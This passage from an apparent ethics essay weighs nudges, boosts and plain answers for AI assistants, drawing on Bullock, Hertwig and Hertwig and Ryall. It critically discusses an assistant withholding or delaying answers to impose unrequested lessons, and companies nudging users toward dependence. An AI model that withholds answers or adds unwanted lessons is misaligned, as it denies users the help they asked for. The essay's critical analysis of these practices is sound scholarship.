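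*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a 2017 comment on Tsai, agrees that giving someone reasons can be wrong, but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. If an assistant's developers added lessons to every answer just because reviewers liked them, they wouldn't be acting out of distrust, so Tsai would have less reason to object. But a user who wanted only the figures would still get a lesson against her will. An assistant can also find out what users want more easily than users can find out what its developers think of them.

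Developers would still give offence if they taught only those who seem able to learn. Galley argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that declining to persuade someone on a moral matter because one distrusts their reasoning is itself paternalistic. Similarly, an assistant that offered lessons on risk only to people who wrote fluently would underestimate everyone else.

Teaching becomes withholding when the assistant could answer a user's question but makes her learn something first. Suppose 1,000 users ask about the post, and the assistant puts a five-minute lesson before the answer. If 400 leave before the lesson ends, it has filtered out the answer for them. If the answer comes first, those 400 can ignore the lesson and still have what they asked for. Withholding the answer is fine when the user wants that, as a student practising for an exam might.

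A lesson can interfere with someone's inquiry even if it follows a full answer, because Bullock counts telling people what they would rather not know as interference. This may be justified if it protects others. Bernal and Axtell describe an example of Bondy's in which someone corners a legislator during a coffee break and summarises a climate report that the legislator has been avoiding. Bondy thinks this is justified because better-informed legislators make better policy for the public. A woman deciding whether to take a pill mainly affects herself, so that justification doesn't apply. It might apply if she wanted help sending an alarming message to 10,000 followers, but the assistant would then be teaching her mainly for their sake.

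### Bullock's dilemma

Bullock asks why anyone should value making another person epistemically better off, and argues that both possible answers create problems for epistemic paternalism.

If better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just a form of ordinary paternalism. It should then also allow interference that makes people's beliefs worse, whenever this improves their lives. Bullock's examples include exaggerating the dangers of drugs, giving patients placebos and encouraging an inflated self-image that protects people from depression. Bullock doesn't claim that all of these work, and notes that lying about drugs may have done more harm than good. But if they did work, someone who valued truth only for the sake of welfare could not object that they mislead people. A rule that paternalists may interfere only to improve beliefs would not help. If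 welfare justifies interference, this rule is as arbitrary as allowing interference only to improve dental health.

If truth matters for its own sake, epistemic paternalism remains distinct from other kinds of paternalism, but it is unclear why truth should override people's wishes. Few people would think the value of knowing quantum mechanics justifies secretly teaching it to someone in their sleep.

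The first half of the dilemma also applies to boosts. A developer whose only reason for teaching people to understand risks is to improve their health has a reason to stop if the lessons make them less healthy. Bovens accepts something like this when he suggests that health authorities might explain cancer screening a little less clearly to save more lives.

Pang replies that Bullock's idea of a good life is too narrow. Pang argues that knowledge is part of a good life as well as a means to other benefits, so epistemic paternalism can serve people's welfare and still have a distinctive aim. This is plausible, but developers would have to decide how much health to give up for a given gain in understanding, and users may disagree about that.

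Others challenge Bullock's view of personal sovereignty, which is people's claim to decide whether others interfere with them. According to Bernal and Axtell, Croce adopts a different model of autonomy and defends epistemic paternalism for a limited range of cognitive projects. Godden argues that people who know they have blind spots can have good reason to consent to interference, and that interference may be permissible without consent if a blind spot hides the reasons for it. Letting a developer act on that second claim would be risky, because the developer could treat every refusal as a sign of a blind spot.

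Boosts that people can decline mostly avoid the dilemma. Bullock contrasts paternalism with "a consensual interaction", and a user who accepts a lesson after an honest description of it has consented. The developers haven't gone against her wishes, so they don't have to show that truth outweighs them. The dilemma still applies to lessons that come before an answer and to offers repeated after the user has refused.

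Developers who offer boosts must choose which lessons to include. Suppose one lesson would prevent 50 false beliefs a year about celebrities, and another would prevent 2 about medicines. Counting the false beliefs prevented favours the celebrity lesson, although most users would surely prefer the other. Developers therefore need some view of what is good for users, even when they force nothing on them.

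### Replies to the residual argument

Supporters of boosts can reply that a competence serves whatever purpose the user has. Someone who understands absolute risks can use them to decide for or against the pill. This is an advantage over a nudge, but a skill that serves any purpose may still favour one way of thinking. Deference to experts is useful for many purposes, but people who prefer to check things for themselves would object to being trained in it. A competence can also serve bad purposes. Guo and colleagues kept their briefings from the public to prevent misuse, and in doing so they decided who should have the skill.

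People often approve of a skill once they have learned it, but this may not justify the choice to teach it, because the training may have caused the approval. Someone trained to trust experts will probably approve of the training if experts recommend it, while someone trained to distrust experts may take their criticism of the training as a sign that it worked. Developers could get better evidence by telling trained users where the skill fails and what they could have learned instead, then asking whether they would still choose the same lesson. If 80 of 100 said yes, that would be some evidence that the lesson was a good choice.

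The best reply is to let users choose their lessons. The assistant could offer one on absolute risks, one on investigating sources and one on choosing an expert, with a sentence on the assumptions behind each. Users could also suggest lessons or ask for something else. The developers would still influence the choice through the order and wording of the list, and beginners might choose badly. But users would make much of the selection themselves, which is impossible according to the residual argument.

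### The comparison with education

Schools also select what to teach, and few people object to compulsory arithmetic. Hertwig and colleagues treat boosting as part of education and training, and say that lifelong investment in competences is essential for civilisation and prosperity. They were replying to Bovens, who doubts that improving people is a good way to improve society. He recalls the Fellowship of the New Life, a Victorian London group that hoped to build a better world by perfecting its members' characters. Hertwig and colleagues are surely right that education is valuable. The remaining dispute is about who decides for other people, which the Fellowship example doesn't address because its members were working on their own characters.

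Adults have to decide which competences children should build. Bullock calls epistemic paternalism soft when it is directed at people who are judged unable to make decisions about their own inquiry, and hard when it is directed at competent adults, and suggests that a child's education may be the soft kind. Parents can also read a public school's syllabus, and voters can change it. Users have no such control over an assistant's lessons, even if its developers publish how they choose those lessons.

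Adults can consent to education without knowing exactly what they will learn. Pang considers pupils who study Newtonian physics without knowing that quantum mechanics comes later. If this were enough to show that they hadn't consented, much ordinary teaching would lack consent too, even though many students choose their courses. Similarly, a user who signs up for a course on judging health news has agreed to let someone else plan it, but a user who asks one question about a pill hasn't agreed to a course. The parallel with education therefore supports courses that adults choose, but not lessons that an assistant slips into its answers.

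### The objections that survive

The most defensible boost comes after a full answer and offers the user a choice of lessons, which she can decline. It doesn't restrict her inquiry, and she learns only what she has agreed to learn. If everyone gets the same offer, she also has little reason to feel insulted. The objections about restricted inquiry, consent and insult apply again when the lesson delays or replaces the answer.

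Whether the objection about dependence holds depends on the skill being taught. A user who learns to work out absolute risks needs less help with the next post. A user who learns to defer to experts still depends on them, which may be reasonable, but a lesson that presents the assistant as the expert would make her more dependent on the assistant.

The objection about fallible judgment applies even to the most defensible boost. Joshi's *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* discusses how pieces of evidence can affect someone's other beliefs, and a skill can affect those beliefs even more widely. A mistaken filter about one pill misleads users about that pill, but if a rule is wrong about 1 post in 20, someone who applies it to 200 posts a year will be misled about ten times a year. Users can in principle notice that a rule is failing and drop it. This is hardest with rules about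 whom to trust, because someone who has learned to dismiss a source may never see the evidence that the source was right.

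## How to choose between a nudge, a boost and a plain answer

An optional lesson can be morally unobjectionable and still waste the user's time, so developers need to decide when to offer one. Researchers have published rules to help governments choose between nudges and boosts. Developers could adapt these rules, but an assistant can also give a plain answer. That is usually what the user asked for, so the assistant should use a nudge or a boost only when it would improve on a plain answer.

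### Hertwig's six rules

Hertwig (2017), in *When to consider boosting*, proposes rules that can be summarised as follows.

1. Nudge if people lack the ability or motivation to learn a skill.
2. Boost if policymakers are unsure of people's goals, or if those goals vary or conflict.
3. Avoid nudges that work only when people don't notice them.
4. Boost if governments may not act in people's interests, or if they let companies set up harmful choice architectures.
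5. Boost if the aim is a lasting change that carries over to other settings.
6. If one kind of intervention is likely to have harmful side effects, consider the other.

Hertwig did not claim that boosts are generally better, though by 2025 Hertwig and colleagues were calling for a move toward them. An intervention must meet the first four rules, whatever its other advantages. Policymakers weigh the last two against drawbacks, including the effort of deciding and the harm from mistakes. A default saves people effort, but it causes mistakes when it doesn't suit them and they don't change it.

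The first two rules can conflict. Suppose a user doesn't want to learn how to compare risks, and the developers can't tell whether she is choosing a pill, writing an essay or worrying about her sister. The first rule counts against a lesson and the second against a nudge. The assistant can avoid both by giving only the two absolute risks.

The fourth rule can favour a boost even when the assistant is honest. According to Hertwig, the medical industry often reports benefits as relative risks, which look large, and harms as absolute risks, which look small. Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 4 to 2 in 1,000 and increases strokes from 2 to 4 in 1,000. An advert could truthfully say that the drug halves deaths and adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a stroke. An assistant can't correct every advert its users see, but it can teach them to recognise this trick.

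Hertwig also notes that financial education seems to work better when it comes just before the decision it is meant to improve. An assistant is well placed to offer this timing, because it can often tell from a user's question when a skill would be useful.

### What each intervention needs in order to work

Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies*, leave ethics aside and ask only whether an intervention will work. They model a person's behaviour, B, as the result of applying a mental shortcut, h. A nudge changes the environment, E, and they write B = h(E) because they assume that a given environment always triggers the same shortcut. A boost adds to R, the set of shortcuts the person can choose from, so they write B = h(R, E).

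For example, an employer who wants staff to exercise could enrol them in a gym by default or teach them "temptation bundling", which means saving something enjoyable for the gym. In one experiment, people advised to listen to certain audiobooks only while exercising went to the gym 1.42 times a week, compared with 0.94 times for a control group given a bookshop voucher of the same value. The default works only if people tend to accept defaults, while bundling requires them to learn the trick and keep using it.

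The framework lists seven such conditions. The last column of the table applies them to an assistant.

| Condition | Needed for | Question for developers |
|---|---|---|
| The environment reliably triggers the shortcut | Nudge | Will users still respond to the wording if they know why it is there? |
| People use similar shortcuts | Nudge | Does a reassuring opening reassure most users, or does it make some suspicious? |
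| The effect survives repetition | Nudge | Will users still notice the warning after 100 answers? |
| People are motivated | Boost | Does this user want to learn? |
| The skill is teachable | Boost | Can the assistant teach it in a few minutes? |
| People know when to use it | Boost | Can users tell which posts call for it? |
| People have the necessary resources | Boost | Will users have the time and sources to apply it? |

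Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues add that people are unlikely to keep using a new skill unless they can see that it helps. Someone who tries temptation bundling soon knows whether they are going to the gym more often, but someone who misjudges a post may never find out. An assistant could give this feedback by letting users judge a post first and then showing them the evidence, if its own judgment is good enough.

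### Four questions about a particular user

Together, the two sets of rules suggest four questions that developers can ask about a user's request.

Whether the user is willing to learn is the easiest question to settle, because the assistant can offer a lesson after the answer and see whether she accepts. If she declines, that is a reason to leave her with the plain answer. A user who doesn't want a lesson may still be able to understand two figures, so she doesn't necessarily need a nudge, even though Hertwig's first rule might seem to recommend one.

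A lesson is more useful the more often the problem will recur. Suppose a five-minute lesson reduces the share of risk claims that people misread from 30 to 20 per cent. Someone who sees 100 such claims a year will make about 10 fewer mistakes a year, while someone who sees one a year will avoid, on average, one mistake every ten years.

If a mistake could cause serious harm within hours, the assistant should give the most important information first, make it hard to miss, and leave any lesson for later.

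Finally, developers need to ask how sure they are of the user's goals. They can be fairly sure that someone with chest pain wants to survive, so it is easy to defend emphasising the advice to get help. But they know much less about how a healthy woman weighs a small risk of blood clots against the convenience of a pill.

### Why a company might withhold a free boost

These questions help only if the people asking them want what is best for the user. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues assume that policymakers do. *Nudge Versus Boost: Agency Dynamics Under Libertarian Paternalism* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2020) shows what can happen when they don't. In its model, a policymaker and a person with a lasting bias repeatedly go through the same steps.

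1. Chance determines which of two actions is best for the person, which one the policymaker prefers, and a context, such as a test result.
2. The policymaker sees the context and then does nothing, nudges the person by changing how the context appears to them, or boosts them.
3. The person takes the action that seems best to them.
4. Each side gains a point if the action is the right one by its own standard and loses a point if not.

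A boost in this model is free, works at once and removes the bias for good. It also permanently ends the policymaker's power to nudge, whereas a policymaker who nudges first can still boost later.

Suppose an AI company and a user want the same outcome on 90 of 100 questions. On the other 10, the company wants the user to rely on its assistant, but the user would do better to check elsewhere. Each gains a point for every question that turns out the way they want and loses a point for every one that doesn't. If the company's nudges always work, the company scores 100 and the user scores 80. If a boost instead enables the user to choose well every time, the scores are reversed.

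The company's best policy is therefore never to boost, even on the 90 questions where a boost would suit both sides. Hertwig and Ryall prove this for a model with two contexts, where nudges work in both and goals conflict in one. Real boosts take time and money, which would make policymakers even more reluctant to provide them.

A nudge can work against a person's preferences even when the policymaker isn't selfish. In one of Hertwig and Ryall's examples, an elderly man has symptoms of either colitis or colon cancer, and wants natural remedies unless it is cancer. The policymaker prefers conventional drugs for colitis, because they often work, but opposes expensive cancer treatment that would barely prolong the man's life. The man makes the right choice by his own preferences 90 per cent of the time when left alone, 95 per cent after a boost and 10 per cent when nudged.

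A policymaker may still boost if nudges don't work in the context where the policymaker and the person agree, because only a boost will then get the person to act as both would want. This is more likely if the policymaker is impatient and so cares little about losing the chance to nudge later. A politician who expects to leave office soon may therefore have more reason to boost than a company that hopes to keep a customer for ten years.

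The threat of dismissal also helps, but only partly. In a three-round version of the model, the policymaker earns a bonus if the person's overall results are acceptable. The policymaker always nudges in the first round, and boosts later only if poor results have put the bonus at risk and a boost could still save it. If the person happens to do well despite the nudges, the policymaker keeps nudging. Users can leave an assistant that serves them badly, but only if they notice, and a false belief about a pill may never have visible consequences.

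### Which assumptions apply to AI companies

The assumption of repeated dealings fits AI companies well, since many people use the same assistant every day. A conflict of goals is also plausible. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* says the industry is moving toward business models that depend on keeping users, and Lopez-Lopez and colleagues warn that AI providers' commercial incentives often diverge from the public interest. A company that profits from continued use also has a motive the model leaves out. If users learn to manage without the assistant, the company may lose business even if it never intended to nudge them.

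Other assumptions fit less well. Nudges are powerful in the model, but most real ones have small effects, so the power to use them may not be worth much. A boost also removes less of that power in practice. Users who have learned to ask for absolute risks may still be swayed by the order of an assistant's sources, so a company could teach that skill and still use the order to influence them. And people in the model can get a boost only from the policymaker, but users can learn from schools, libraries or a rival company that advertises its assistant's lessons.

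Hertwig considered it unclear how far the result applies to real policymakers. It is a reason to look for a similar pattern among AI companies, but not evidence that one exists. One sign would be an assistant that taught users to check websites and adverts but never its own answers, though there could be an innocent explanation, such as more demand for lessons about websites. Better evidence would be whether a company kept a lesson that, in its own trials, improved users' unaided judgment but reduced their weekly use of the assistant by, say, 5 per cent. Outsiders can find out only if companies publish such results or let others run the trials.

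A company's good intentions would not rule out harmful nudges either. Hertwig and Ryall show that a well-meaning policymaker with mistaken beliefs can choose the same harmful nudges as a self-interested one.

### Self-nudging

Users can reduce their reliance on a company's motives by choosing nudges for themselves. Reijula and Hertwig developed this idea, called self-nudging, in a 2022 paper. For example, users can set a browser to open on a news page instead of a sports page. They can also give an assistant a standing instruction to present the strongest counterargument, which, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues point out, saves them from remembering to ask each time.

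When a user instructs an assistant to nudge her, the objections about consent and disrespect no longer apply, because she has decided what help she needs. She also remains free to inquire as she likes, as long as she can delete the instruction. Hertwig argues that autonomy stays intact when the same person nudges and is nudged. But that person must understand the nudge as well as a professional designer would. A user who copies a recommended instruction without knowing what it does is still relying on whoever wrote it.

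Letting the user choose the kind of correction she wants only partly answers the objection about fallible judgment, because the assistant still chooses the counterargument. If it has told her that the pill adds little risk, a good counterargument is that the risk is much higher for women with certain inherited conditions. A weak one, such as the claim that hormones are unnatural, would make the original answer look stronger than it is.

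The user may also still depend on the assistant. After reading 200 counterarguments, she may be no better at thinking of one herself. She could find out by turning the instruction off for a week and writing her own. If she can now do it, the self-nudge has also worked as a boost.

Self-nudging also does little for people who don't think they need it. Developers could suggest instructions to everyone, but their choice of suggestions would itself be a nudge.

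### How much friction is too much

Lessons and questions from the assistant can slow users down, and so can standing instructions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, leaves open what the "optimal amount of cognitive 'friction'" is and when developers are justified in upholding standards of reasoning on users' behalf. Users who get a quick answer may never understand the subject more deeply, but they may find the assistant pedantic if it adds perspectives they didn't ask for.

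Their proposals depend heavily on what the user wants. If a student shares some notes, an assistant could, "if the user so wishes", ask what the student thinks of the structure instead of offering to write the essay. They also suggest a marketplace where people choose between assistants with different approaches, using clear labels and independent tests to decide. This would give users more control over friction in general.

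Choosing an assistant doesn't settle how much it should slow users down before each answer. Suppose an assistant asks a ten-second question before each of 1,000 answers. That takes almost three hours of users' time. If only 50 of the answers affect anything important, asking before those 50 takes about eight minutes and could prevent the same serious mistakes. Identifying the 50 is hard, and the assistant will sometimes get it wrong. It should therefore let users skip the question, and it should not ask one when someone needs an answer urgently.

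### An urgent medical question

A woman who started the new pill a month ago writes late at night that one calf is swollen and painful and that she is short of breath. She asks whether it can wait until morning. The assistant should tell her to call an ambulance now, because she may have a clot that has reached her lungs.

An error could be fatal, the user has no time to learn anything, and her goal is hardly in doubt, so the assistant can put the instruction first, in bold, and explain it afterwards. This emphasis is a nudge, but it is easy to defend because she can see both the advice and the reason for it.

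Quoting the absolute risk of 2 in 7,000 would be a mistake here, because that figure describes women who take the pill in general, and her symptoms make a clot far more likely.

She may also have told the assistant to always give the strongest counterargument, which here is that most swollen calves are harmless. Including it could delay her call, but leaving it out would override her choice. Developers can avoid this conflict by asking users, when they write such an instruction, whether it should apply in emergencies. If nobody has asked her, the assistant should give only the warning and explain later why it left out the counterargument.

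### A recurring news habit

Another user pastes an alarming health story into the assistant every weekday morning and asks whether it is true. Each mistake probably does him little harm, but the problem recurs about 250 times a year, so he is a good candidate for a boost if he wants one.

The assistant should still answer his question first. It could then mention, once, that he seems to ask about such stories often, and offer to teach him how to check them. If he declines, it should go back to plain answers without repeating the offer every morning. A warning under each story would be a poor substitute because he would probably stop noticing it.

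A lesson in judging stories may help a user mainly with the ones he doesn't bring to the assistant. Suppose the assistant judges 95 of 100 stories correctly, while the user judges 75 correctly before the lesson and 85 after it. He would still do better to ask the assistant. But if he sees 1,000 stories a year and asks about only 250, the lesson could prevent 75 mistakes among the other 750.

He could combine the lesson with a self-nudge by telling the assistant to ask for his own verdict before it answers questions about the news. This would give him practice and immediate feedback, and would also show him when he no longer needed the instruction, or when he was typing "false" every morning without thinking.

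### An idle query

If someone waiting for a bus asks how many hearts an octopus has, the assistant should say three. The question may never come up again, a mistake would do almost no harm, and the developers don't know why the person wants to know. A lesson on checking sources would take too long, and asking the person to guess first would irritate them unless they had asked for a quiz.

The choice is harder when an important question looks idle. A man who has just seen the post about the pill might ask, out of curiosity, whether it really doubles the risk of clots. A woman deciding whether to take the pill might use the same words. The plain answer suits them both, since it takes a few seconds to read and contains the figures she needs. The assistant can add that the risk is higher for some people and offer to go through the risk factors. The man can ignore the offer, and the woman can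 mention her family history.
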